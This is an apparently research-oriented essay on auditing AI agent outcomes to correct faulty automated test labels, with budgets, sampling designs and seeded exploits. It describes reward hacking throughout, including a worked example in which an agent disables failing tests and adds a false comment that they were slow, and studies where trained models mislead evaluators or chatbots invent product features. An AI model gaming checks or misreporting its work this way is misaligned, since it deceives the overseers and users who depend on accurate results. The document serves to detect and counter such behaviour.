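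An agent can take a forbidden step and still solve the task, as happened in 50 of the 1,000 episodes with the setup action in the invented data set. The auditor should label these episodes as successes and record the forbidden edit separately, so that the label measures only whether the agent solved the task. The overseer can still penalize the edit directly.

### When auditors disagree or cannot tell

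A second auditor should label a random share of the cases, perhaps one in five, without seeing the first verdict. The two auditors can then discuss their disagreements and revise their verdicts. The record should keep both original verdicts, since only independent verdicts show how often auditors disagree.

Experts can agree surprisingly little when there is nothing to run or test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The study measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

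They agreed 53% of the time before discussion, hardly better than chance, and 49% afterward. Agreement reached 68% only on the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher was strongly confident after discussion. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate agreement on these pairs at 77%. Another calculation gives 83% but covers only 50 of them.

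Some disagreements in *TASTE* were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which a commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper considered too short to form a considered opinion. Auditors can run code as well as read it, so they should agree more often. But the high agreement in *TASTE* came largely from discarding unclear cases, and an overseer who needs a label for every sampled outcome cannot discard any.

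Auditors therefore need the option to answer "cannot tell". Such cases should go first to a more experienced auditor or one with more time. For those that remain undecided, the overseer has to choose how they enter training, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose that auditors of the invented data set label everything correctly except that, among the passes, they cannot decide on 20% of the exploits and 2% of the real solutions. The setup action's true value is 0.05. Its value under each treatment would be:

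| Treatment of undecided cases | Value of the setup action | Value of the other episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Count as success | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Leave out | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Count as failure | 0.05 | 0.57 |

Leaving out undecidable cases gives the agent a reason to destroy evidence. If the setup action also made 90% of the exploits undecidable, leaving those cases out would raise the action's value to 0.18, while counting them as failures would keep it at 0.05. Counting them as failures is the safer default when the foresight model's predictions will serve as a reward, although it also steers the agent away from honest work that is hard to check. The overseer can train the model both ways and see which actions change rank. If an important action does, the undecidable cases deserve more auditing time.

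### One coding episode from start to label

Suppose users of a billing program report that exported invoices show the wrong total after a refund. An agent works on the bug for 14 steps, and the project's test suite provides the automated signal.

A developer who knows the program writes the criteria before anyone looks at the result. Totals must be correct for any mix of charges and refunds in both the spreadsheet and PDF exports, and nothing else may break.

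The auditor receives the original project and the agent's changes, but not the test result or the agent's summary. The changes include an edit to the test configuration. The auditor applies only the source code changes to a fresh copy of the project, keeps the original configuration, and runs the tests. Two refund tests fail. The auditor then tries some new invoices. The total is right for an invoice with one refund but wrong for an invoice with two, and the PDF export still has the original bug. The provisional verdict is "not solved".

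According to the log, the agent ran the tests at step 5 and the same two failed. At step 6, it changed the configuration to skip the file containing them and added a comment that the tests were slow. It did no further work on refunds, and the final test run passed. The auditor times the skipped tests, finds that they take less than a second, and records an exploit with step 6 as the setup action.

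A second auditor, working independently, also finds the task unsolved but believes the comment and classifies the failure as an honest mistake. After seeing the timing, this auditor agrees that it was an exploit. The record keeps both auditors' initial verdicts. Their disagreement doesn't affect the label, which is 0 either way, but it does affect the overseer's estimate of how common exploits are.

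The overseer reveals the automated score only at this point. The episode passed the tests, so it was an accepted error. All 14 steps get a 0 in the foresight model's training data, including the sensible early ones in which the agent read the code. Steps like these also occur in many episodes that end well, so their average value stays high. The average for skipping the failing tests falls because doing so rarely leads to a real fix.

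### How trained models mislead evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to earn high ratings from people, usually by using an automatic stand-in for the human raters. In one experiment, students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. In the other, evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, and they could consult the passage.

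| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |

These rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators put slightly more effort into the trained model's programs, spending longer on them (558 seconds on average, against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

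The programming experiment suggests why the evaluators failed. A pilot study had shown that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. After this training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas before it they usually failed the first one. One such program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests. An auditor whose checks resemble the training reward will probably miss the same errors the reward missed.

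The study's broader claim, that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, has since come into question. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passage at all, so it could reward a convincing argument but not a correct answer. (The original authors replied that limited information was part of the design.)

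When Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, although that model learned little. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have encouraged dense code.

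This criticism matters less for auditing than for RLHF, because people who could run the wrong programs still accepted almost half of them, regardless of what had produced them. The figures come from 7-billion-parameter models and students working under a time limit, so they are a poor guide to how often a professional auditor with several hours would fail today. They do show that the failure rate can rise as the agent trains, so the overseer has to keep measuring it.

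### Measuring the miss rate with seeded exploits

The miss rate is the share of exploits that auditors wrongly label as successes. Ordinary audits cannot reveal it, because a missed exploit looks like any other success in the records. The overseer can estimate it by planting known exploits among the audited cases without telling the auditors which ones they are. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

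If the overseer plants *n* exploits and the auditors label *k* of them as successes, the estimated miss rate is

$$\hat m=\frac{k}{n}$$

If the auditors miss 5 of 50, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. Even if they catch all 50, the true miss rate could still be around 6%.

One source of exploits to plant is FrontierCode's quality control. Each task's author acted as a lazy or adversarial programmer and tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, and Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looked for further ways to cheat. Lu and colleagues used these attempts to improve the grading criteria, but the same solutions could test auditors. Another source is tasks that nobody can solve honestly, like those in ImpossibleBench, but the auditors must not be able to tell that the task is impossible, or they will know the answer in advance.

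A miss rate based on exploits from earlier audits will be too low, because those are the exploits that auditors managed to catch.

The auditors' combined miss rate on planted exploits also depends on how many of each kind the overseer planted. Suppose auditors miss 2 of 40 planted exploits that skip tests (5%) and 12 of 30 that recognize specific test inputs (40%), for a combined miss rate of 14 / 70 = 20%. If the same auditors find 95 test-skipping exploits and 6 input-recognizing ones among the agent's real episodes, the estimated totals are 95 / 0.95 = 100 and 6 / 0.60 = 10. The auditors have therefore missed about 9 of 110 real exploits, or 8%.

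The second auditor provides another estimate of the total number of exploits. If one auditor finds 40 exploits in a set of cases, the other finds 35, and 28 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 35 / 28 = 50. Together they found 47, which leaves about three that neither found. This assumes that the auditors miss exploits independently, but both are likely to overlook the same well-disguised ones, so the true total is probably higher.

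The overseer should also plant correct but unusual solutions to measure how often auditors reject honest work, because auditors could otherwise achieve a miss rate of zero by rejecting everything. FrontierCode used such solutions to find criteria that were too rigid.

Planted exploits measure only how well auditors catch the kinds of cheating that somebody thought to plant. An agent may discover a new kind, and the auditors' miss rate for it could be close to 100%. The overseer can reduce this problem by telling the strongest available model how the auditors work and asking it to write new exploits for each round.

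### What different sources of labels can catch

The auditor doesn't have to be a person, and the label doesn't have to come from a single source.

| Source | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Memorized answers, edited test files, and any failure that someone specified in advance | Failures that nobody anticipated |
| AI investigators with tools | Suspicious steps in long logs, and errors that a new test can expose | Failures that are a matter of judgment, or that the agent's own model would also overlook |
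| Human experts | Misunderstood intentions and poor design | Subtle errors in long or unreadable work, especially under time pressure |
| Delayed real-world results | Failures that no checker foresaw | Harm that leaves no visible trace or appears after the label is due |

Held-out tests are the easiest to apply to every outcome, but like the automated signal, they catch only the failures that someone thought of beforehand.

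AI investigators can write new tests for each case and read every line of a log. During the audit of FrontierCode 2.0, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in code that a project had already merged, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers after human review. Models do worse when a question has no test. On the TASTE pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, and most of the other models were close to chance. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals was reversed. An overseer should plant exploits for AI investigators to find, just as for human investigators, and be wary of using the same model as both agent and investigator.

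Human experts are most useful where success depends on what the user meant. They are also the obvious choice to resolve cases where tests and AI investigators disagree.

Delayed results include bug reports, security incidents and whether the new code stays in the project. They can reveal failures that every earlier check missed, but many arrive too late for training. They are also ambiguous. A faulty feature may have no bug reports because nobody has used it yet, and a good solution may fail because a later change broke it. Researchers also disagree about whether consequences should influence an agent's reward at all.

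### Whether raters should see the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that raters should see the consequences of a chatbot's advice before scoring it. Someone who rates the advice right away has to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction, so training rewards advice that raises expectations. In their method, hindsight feedback, a simulator plays out what happens after the advice, and the rater scores the advice after seeing the result. The simulator doesn't have access to the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. According to the paper's analysis, this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

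In the main experiment, a customer wants to buy a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which products have it. The customer's utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the highest possible utility is 1. Language models played the customers during training, and 200 people then tried the finished chatbots.

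| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

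Farquhar and colleagues respond that this kind of flattery is a single-step hack, and that hindsight feedback still lets agents learn multi-step hacks. They cite the loan experiment, in which hacking returned with the frozen policy. They would keep outcomes out of the ratings and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as better tools for evaluating AI work.

The two experiments differ in what happens after the rated action. In the shop, the chatbot gives its advice and has no further influence on whether the product has 8K resolution. An agent on a long task keeps acting, so the consequences of an early step include the agent's later actions, such as any exploit that the step set up.

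An outcome audit is a form of hindsight feedback, so the objection applies to it too. The audit differs from the method in *RLHS* because the auditor also examines how the result came about. If the auditor recognizes an exploit, the episode counts as a failure and the setup action gets no credit. But the setup action still gets full credit for an exploit the auditor misses, as the objection predicts, so the strength of the objection depends heavily on how often the auditor misses exploits.

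An audit that examines one outcome at a time can miss an exploit that leaves no sign in any single outcome. In the loan experiment, no single summary or decision showed the influence of nationality, and only the counterfactual test revealed it. If the success criteria forbid the agent from using certain information, the audit needs to include a rerun with that information changed.

The disagreement is partly about timing. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of that time, and that developers should first try to detect and correct reward hacking. Their argument against outcome-based rewards is mainly about more capable agents, whose exploits people can no longer recognize. Planted exploits are one way to notice when auditors are approaching that point, as long as the people who write them can still invent exploits as good as the agent's.

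## Choosing which outcomes to audit within a budget

An audit like the one of the billing program takes an expert much of an hour, so the overseer can audit only a small share of episodes. If the overseer chooses those episodes badly, the auditors will spend most of their time confirming honest work and may never see a rare exploit.

### What an audited label costs

The nearest published figures for human audit time come from building and repairing benchmarks. Repairing SWE-Bench Pro took engineers about 50 minutes per task, and writing FrontierCode took maintainers more than 40 hours per task. Unlike a repaired task, which can grade any number of attempts, an audit covers a single outcome. Ten minutes per audit is probably too short, since students given that long to judge a program accepted almost half of the trained model's incorrect programs.

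The calculations below use invented prices. Auditing an episode that passed the tests takes an hour and costs $120, because the auditor has to look for an exploit without knowing what form it takes. Auditing a failed episode takes 15 minutes and costs $30, because most failed attempts have an obvious defect. At these prices, auditing all 10,000 episodes in the invented data set would cost $840,000.

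AI graders are far cheaper. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reports that grading 1,000 medical tasks from the HealthBench benchmark cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, $99.70 with GPT-5.5, and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small model that anyone can download. Opus used about four times as many tokens as Gemma but cost almost 300 times as much, so most of the difference comes from the price per token.

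The study tested whether training suffers when a cheap model does the grading. Each of its medical, legal and financial tasks has a weighted list of criteria instead of unit tests, and the grader decides which criteria an answer meets. The researchers compared 52 candidate graders with Opus, picked 12, and used them to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Opus, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then served as reference judges for the trained models.

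Training the largest model with Gemma 4 26B as the grader produced, on average, 95% of the improvement achieved with the best grader in each comparison, at about 1% of the reference judges' grading cost. An even cheaper option produced 82% on average, but only 46% on the full set of medical tasks. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the training results, which biases the comparison in its favor. They also couldn't afford to train with the reference judges, so it is unknown whether those judges would have produced better models.

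These results don't settle how to deal with exploits, because the reference judges are AI models too, and an exploit that fooled all of them would count as an improvement. Two human experts found no errors in Opus's verdicts, but they checked only 50 criteria.

The researchers also measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, none of which came from a model that had learned to write answers that get high grades from the grader. A grader can do well on such answers and still fail in training. On the hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B each had an F1 score (a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1) of 0.76 against the reference judges. Qwen3 8B scored 0.16 before training. Its score rose to 0.34 when Gemma graded it and fell to 0.08 when it graded itself, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

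Plesner and colleagues did not test for reward hacking, but they noticed that answers to the legal and financial tasks at least doubled in length during training, until many hit the length limit. They could not tell whether the extra text was useful or merely earned reward.

For an overseer who audits a few hundred outcomes, a cheap grader saves very little. Opus costs about 13 cents per medical task, and even if a long coding episode costs many times that, the human hour is still the main expense. Cheap graders are more useful for scoring all 10,000 episodes to show auditors where to look. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) examines how to divide work between a cheap rater and an expensive one, and finds that the benefit depends partly on how unevenly the cheap rater's errors are distributed. They are distributed very unevenly in the invented data set, where the tests are wrong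 on 94% of the passes with the setup action and only 2% of the other passes.

### Uniform, stratified and targeted audits

The simplest design gives every episode the same audit probability, which is the chance, fixed in advance, that the overseer audits it. With 500 audits for 10,000 episodes, this chance is 5%. The sample would include about 45 of the 900 exploits and 10 of the 200 rejected successes. The overseer can sample uniformly without a theory about where the exploits are, but about half of the audits would go to honest work that passed.

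A stratified design sorts the episodes into groups using facts available before the audit, then draws a chosen number at random from each group to audit. Two useful facts are whether the episode passed the tests and whether it contains a suspected setup action. A program can often detect the setup action, for example by searching the logs for edits to the test configuration.

A targeted design gives each episode its own audit probability. To estimate an average from a fixed number of audits, according to *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), the best probability is

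$$\pi_i\propto\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y_i-f_i)^2\right]}$$

where *Y<sub>i</sub>* is the audited label and *f<sub>i</sub>* is the prediction available without an audit. The overseer should therefore look most often where the prediction is likely to be most wrong. Nobody knows these errors in advance, so *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses the predicting model's own uncertainty instead. If the model gives a success probability *p*, a common measure of uncertainty is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is highest when *p* is one half.

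That measure can be badly misleading for exploits. When a foresight model is trained on test results, its uncertainty is about whether the tests will pass. If a setup action leads to a pass 99% of the time, the measure is 0.10, compared with 0.50 for an honest attempt that is equally likely to pass or fail. Auditors who relied on it would rarely check the agent's most reliable exploit. It is better to select outcomes by the chance that the automated label is wrong, which the overseer can estimate from the pilot audit.

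The overseer could also focus audits on the episodes that the foresight model rates highest, since those contain the actions the agent will learn to repeat. In the invented data set, this would lead the auditors to the setup action but not to rejected successes, which the model underrates.

Targeting audits made a large difference in one set of experiments. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems using GRPO, a method that has the model attempt each problem several times and rewards each attempt according to how it compares with the others. The model could cheat by supplying its own test function, and at the start about a quarter of its attempts were exploits. Each audit ran the problem's real tests, and the budget covered a third of the passing attempts.

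GRPO reinforces an exploit most strongly when few other attempts at the same problem pass. The researchers therefore audited all the passing attempts at a problem together, starting with the problems that had the fewest passes. This nearly eliminated exploits within about ten training steps. When they audited problems in random order with the same budget rule, 36–52% of attempts were exploits by the end, compared with 53% with no audits. Starting with the fewest passes also took about half as many audits as random order, because there were fewer passes to check as the exploits disappeared.

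Auditing a fifth of the passes worked, but auditing a tenth left the exploit rate above 40%. In the successful runs, a detected exploit also received a much lower reward than an ordinary failure. When the two rewards were the same, auditing the problems with the fewest passes was no better than auditing random ones.

These experiments used audits to steer an agent directly, and an audited exploit changed only the rewards for attempts at that problem. A foresight model could apply what it learns from one audited exploit to every episode with the same setup action, so random audits should be more useful to it. The sample that works best for steering may also give poor estimates. Li and colleagues contrast their rule with that of Sakib and colleagues, who start with the problems with the most passes because this makes their estimates less noisy.

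Random audits can sometimes steer training effectively. In the digit-replacement experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ordinary training ended with 2.2% of responses correct. Using audits of every accepted response to correct the training raised this to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. Li and colleagues' random audits covered a larger share of the passes but fed into training differently, so the results depend on how training uses the labels as well as on which outcomes the auditors check.

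### Why every outcome needs a chance of being audited

An audited episode also represents similar episodes that nobody checked. If its audit probability was 5%, it represents 20 episodes, so it is weighted by 20 when correcting the automated labels. If an episode's audit probability is zero, no audited episode represents it, and auditing more of the other episodes doesn't fix this.

This applies to failures as well as passes. If the auditors of the invented data set checked only passes, the 200 rejected successes would keep their wrong labels. The value of the episodes without the setup action would be 0.56 instead of 0.58, a small error overall, but the error would be much larger on a task whose tests reject every correct solution. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* audit only passes and assume that the automated signal never rejects correct work. The audit of SWE-Gym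 found that many coding tasks don't meet this assumption.

Auditing only suspicious episodes creates a similar gap because suspicion can be unreliable. In a *BenchShield* (2026) experiment, a language model looked for reward hacking using the task description, the agent's trajectory and the outcome. It missed 65% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. The trajectory showed what the agent attempted, but the model also needed to know how the grader worked and whether the attempt had affected the reward.

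Suppose this model screened 10,000 episodes, of which 100 were exploits. It would flag 35 exploits and about 6,190 honest episodes, so only 0.6% of the flagged episodes would be exploits, compared with 1.7% of the rest. An overseer who audited only flagged episodes would find fewer exploits per audit than one who chose episodes at random. The experiment was small, and a monitor with access to the grader's code might do much better, but the overseer can only find out by auditing some unflagged episodes too.

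Past errors can mislead in the same way. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) compares sampling rules on pools of 4,000 synthetic records, including a case where the errors had moved without visible sign. With 100 audits, the rule that concentrated on earlier errors had a typical estimation error of 0.066, compared with 0.058 for uniform sampling. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 89% of the time, compared with 94% for uniform sampling. The researchers designed this case to be hard, but an agent that abandons a detected exploit for a new one would create much the same situation.

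The usual solution is to mix targeted and uniform sampling. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) does this in its experiments to keep every episode's audit probability above zero. For example, an overseer with 500 audits could use 400 on suspicious episodes and spread the other 100 evenly over all 10,000, so that every episode has at least a 1% chance of being audited. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* gives a method for adjusting a targeted rule so that it is never worse than either the original rule or uniform sampling.

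The minimum audit probability should not be tiny. At 1%, an audited episode counts as at most 100 episodes. At 0.1%, one surprising exploit would count as 1,000, a tenth of the data set. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) allows auditors to oversample uncertain cases as long as the weights compensate, but warns that small probabilities make the corrections unstable. Noisy corrections can hurt the trained model. In a second task, Li and colleagues also tried auditing randomly chosen passes, weighted by audit probability. These audits also suppressed exploits, but the trained models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than those trained with the targeted design.

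The probabilities must also be known, which rules out choosing cases by feel. After an episode ends, a program should record its audit probability and then draw a random number to decide whether to audit it. The agent should not be able to predict the draw. Auditors can still review other episodes that seem odd, but they should exclude those verdicts from the weighted estimates because the probability of selecting those episodes is unknown.

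### How many audits it takes to find a rare exploit

If a share *p* of episodes contains a certain exploit, the chance that *n* random audits all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the overseer needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

If an exploit occurs in 1% of episodes, auditing 299 randomly chosen episodes gives a 95% chance of catching it at least once. An exploit that occurs in 0.1% of episodes requires about 3,000 audits for the same chance, which would cost about $360,000 at $120 per audit.

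These figures assume that an auditor who sees the exploit recognizes it. If auditors miss it at a rate of *m*, *p* becomes *p*(1 − *m*) in the calculation. With a miss rate of 20%, finding an exploit that appears in 1% of outcomes takes 373 audits instead of 299. If the auditors cannot recognize the exploit at all, auditing more outcomes will not help them find it.

Good targeting greatly reduces the number of audits needed to find an exploit. A 1% exploit occurs in 100 of 10,000 episodes. If a log search narrows the 10,000 to 1,000 that include all 100, one in ten contains the exploit, and 29 random audits give about a 95% chance of finding at least one such episode. The search has to look for signs of the exploit, so it helps more with variants of known exploits than with new ones.

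After seeing one case of an exploit, the overseer still has to work out which step made it possible and search the logs for other episodes containing that step. Those episodes form a new group for the next round of audits.

### Dividing 500 audits over the invented data set

Statisticians have a standard rule for dividing audits among groups, called Neyman allocation. With different prices, the number of audits in group *h* should follow

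$$n_h\propto\frac{N_h\,S_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

where *N<sub>h</sub>* is the number of episodes in the group, *S<sub>h</sub>* is the standard deviation of their true labels, and *c<sub>h</sub>* is the price of an audit. A group deserves more audits if it is large, if its outcomes are mixed, or if checking it is cheap. For labels that are either 0 or 1, *S<sub>h</sub>* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of episodes in the group that are really solved.

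The overseer doesn't know these shares yet but can estimate them from the pilot. Suppose the overseer estimates that the agent solved the task in 6% of the passes with the setup action, 98% of the other passes and 5% of the failures. The standard deviations are then about 0.24, 0.14 and 0.22.

The rule as written gives the most precise estimate of the overall success rate. A foresight model needs the values of particular actions, so the overseer may prefer the most precise comparison between episodes with and without the setup action. *N<sub>h</sub>* then becomes the group's share of the episodes on its side of the comparison. The table shows both versions, along with a uniform sample and a compromise.

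| Episodes | Number | Price per audit | Uniform | Best for overall success rate | Best for comparing actions | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, with setup action | 850 | $120 | 43 | 38 | 189 | 100 |
| Fail, with setup action | 150 | $30 | 7 | 12 | 61 | 20 |
| Pass, without it | 5,150 | $120 | 258 | 135 | 75 | 200 |
| Fail, without it | 3,850 | $30 | 192 | 315 | 175 | 180 |
| Total cost | | | $42,090 | $30,570 | $38,760 | $42,000 |

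The best design for estimating the overall success rate uses the least of the budget because most of its audits are of failures, but it includes only 50 episodes with the setup action. The best design for comparing actions includes 250 such episodes but audits few of the other passes, which contain 100 exploits that follow a different route. Auditing 75 of those other passes gives the overseer a 77% chance of seeing at least one of these exploits, and auditing 200 raises the chance to 98%.

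The compromise costs about the same as the uniform sample. It reduces the standard error of the setup action's value from 0.031 to 0.020 and raises the standard error for the other episodes only from 0.008 to 0.009. The true values differ by 0.53, so any of these designs would show that the setup action is bad. Once the overseer knows about an exploit this blatant, a few dozen audits are enough to estimate its value, and most of the remaining money should go toward finding exploits that nobody suspects yet.

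In practice, a foresight model distinguishes far more than two kinds of episode. Suppose half of the 100 other exploits follow a second setup action that nobody has noticed. Under the compromise, audits have an 86% chance of catching at least one of these 50, but they would probably catch only one or two, too few to estimate a value precisely. The overseer could then put episodes with that action in their own group and audit more of them in the next round.

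### Auditing again as the agent changes

Audited labels describe what an earlier version of the agent did. In Li and colleagues' run without audits, the share of exploits rose from about 24% to 53% in 40 training steps, so an estimate based on audits can be badly out of date within one round of training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that overoptimization is hard to detect without labeled examples from the region the agent is currently exploring. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, an audit-based correction that opposes exploits at one stage of training may weaken or reverse later, even if every audited label is accurate.

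Spreading an audit budget over several rounds is therefore better than using it all at the start. Suppose a new exploit occurs in 0.1% of episodes and doubles in frequency between rounds. If the overseer uses all 500 audits in the first round, the chance of seeing the exploit is 39%. With 100 random audits in each of five rounds, the chance is 96%, because the agent uses the exploit more often in later rounds, though still in only 1.6% of episodes by the fifth. Saving all 500 audits for the fifth round would make detection almost certain, but the agent would have trained on uncorrected rewards in the meantime.

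The overseer should run an audit round before each retraining of the foresight model, and add another if the pass rate jumps, if some action suddenly becomes common, or if a new version of the agent gets different tools. Each round can use what earlier rounds found. In *Pro-Active Inference*, the sampling probabilities change after every label and may depend only on labels already collected. An overseer can follow the same principle by fixing the probabilities at the start of each round.

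Research on RLHF suggests that frequent retraining is not enough by itself. RLHF's reward model, which stands in for human raters, plays a role similar to that of a foresight model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study developers repeatedly retraining the reward model on the agent's latest outputs. The agent moves toward outputs that the reward model overrates, and these fill the next training set, so the agent influences what the reward model learns. Retraining may correct one error while the agent moves on to another, or it may reinforce the error. The researchers call the result alignment collapse.

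One of their experiments is a warning for anyone who relies on audited labels. A simulated agent chose points in a ten-dimensional space, where one location had the highest true utility. A small neural network trained to predict that utility served as the reward model. Over 4,000 rounds, the network received the exact utility of every new point, which amounts to a perfect audit. The agent approached the best location at first and then drifted away.

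The network was learning from only the 50 most recent points. Increasing this to 500 did not reliably prevent the collapse, but keeping every point let the agent get close to the optimum. A larger network trained on only 50 points also largely avoided the collapse. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that collapse is most likely when the reward model is too small to represent the true utility.

They also propose changing the agent's objective to account for its influence on the next reward model. Two versions of this were tested with a 1-billion-parameter language model. A judge preferred the answers in 63% of the comparisons that had a winner for the version that needed access to the true preferences, and in 55% for the version that didn't.

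The evidence comes from small models, and the theory assumes strong convexity, a mathematical regularity that the researchers found their network lacked. Still, keeping old audited labels requires almost no resources, so an overseer has little reason to discard them.

Old labels still correctly record whether the agent solved the task in past episodes, but they can be a poor guide to the current agent's outcomes, because an action that once led to honest fixes may now lead mostly to exploits. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses a similar mismatch with importance weighting, which gives an old example more influence if the current agent would be likely to produce it. Weighting cannot help with an exploit that appears in none of the old episodes, so the overseer also needs fresh audits.

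Repeated rounds are not guaranteed to converge. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) calls a reward model stable if training an agent against it and then retraining it on that agent's outputs yields the same reward model. Known proofs that retraining reaches a stable model require the training loss to be strongly convex, among other conditions, so they don't cover ordinary neural networks. If the audited values barely change over several rounds, the overseer can reasonably audit less often but should continue to plant exploits among the cases. This is because the values would be just as steady if the agent had found an exploit that the auditors cannot recognize.

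## Correcting automated labels with an audited subset

After 500 audits of the invented data set, the overseer has audited labels for 500 episodes and only test results for the other 9,500. Training the foresight model on the 500 alone would discard many correct test results, since the tests are wrong on only 300 of the 9,000 episodes without the setup action. Replacing the 500 test results with audited labels and training on all 10,000 episodes changes very little. If the overseer audits 5% of episodes at random, the auditors see about 40 of the 800 exploits that follow the setup action, and the action's value falls only from 0.85 to 0.81. To do better, the overseer has to use the audited episodes to correct the labels of unaudited ones.

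### Adjusting every label by the average error rates

The simplest correction asks how far each test result can be trusted. The agent solved 5,100 of the 6,000 episodes that passed, or 85%, and 200 of the 4,000 that failed, or 5%. (A real overseer would estimate these shares from the audits.) A program can therefore replace every pass with 0.85 and every fail with 0.05. If *V*<sub>test</sub> is an action's pass rate, its corrected value is

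$$V_{\text{corr}}=0.05+(0.85-0.05)\,V_{\text{test}}$$

This assumes that a pass is equally trustworthy whatever the agent did to get it.

Another version inverts the earlier formula for an action's pass rate when the tests err equally often whatever the agent did. With *a* as the share of unsolved episodes that the tests pass and *b* as the share of solved episodes that they fail, the true value is

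$$V=\frac{V_{\text{test}}-a}{1-a-b}$$

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the invented data set, *a* is 0.19 and *b* is 0.04, so each pass becomes 1.05 and each fail becomes −0.25.

If the errors fall at random, this inversion is exact. The setup action would then have a pass rate of 0.23, and the formula would return the action's true value of 0.05. Replacing passes with 0.85 and fails with 0.05 would leave the estimate at 0.23, because a pass is less likely to reflect a real solution when the action rarely leads to one.

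The denominator, 1 − *a* − *b*, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdict is unrelated to the truth. When *J* is small, a small error in *a* or *b* produces a large error in *V*. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) recommends estimating *J* early in training, because more computation cannot fix a run in which *J* is zero or negative. It also finds that at the same *J*, wrongly accepted answers often do more damage than wrongly rejected ones.

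### Gold loss correction

The overseer can also leave the labels unchanged and adjust the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) describes two ways to do this when the error rates are known. The backward correction multiplies the loss by the inverse of a matrix of error rates, much like the inversion above. The forward correction uses the matrix to convert the model's prediction of the true label into a prediction of the noisy label, then compares that with the noisy label in the data.

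Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, added a small set of trusted labels to estimate the matrix. Their method, gold loss correction, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the untrusted labels, so that it learns to predict the label an example would get, right or wrong.
2. Run it on the trusted examples of each true class *i* and average its predictions. The average for class *j* estimates *C<sub>ij</sub>*, the probability that an example of class *i* gets the label *j*.
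3. Train a new classifier on everything. On untrusted examples, multiply its output *s* by the matrix before computing the loss, so that *C*<sup>T</sup>*s* has to match the noisy label. On trusted examples, compare *s* with the label directly.

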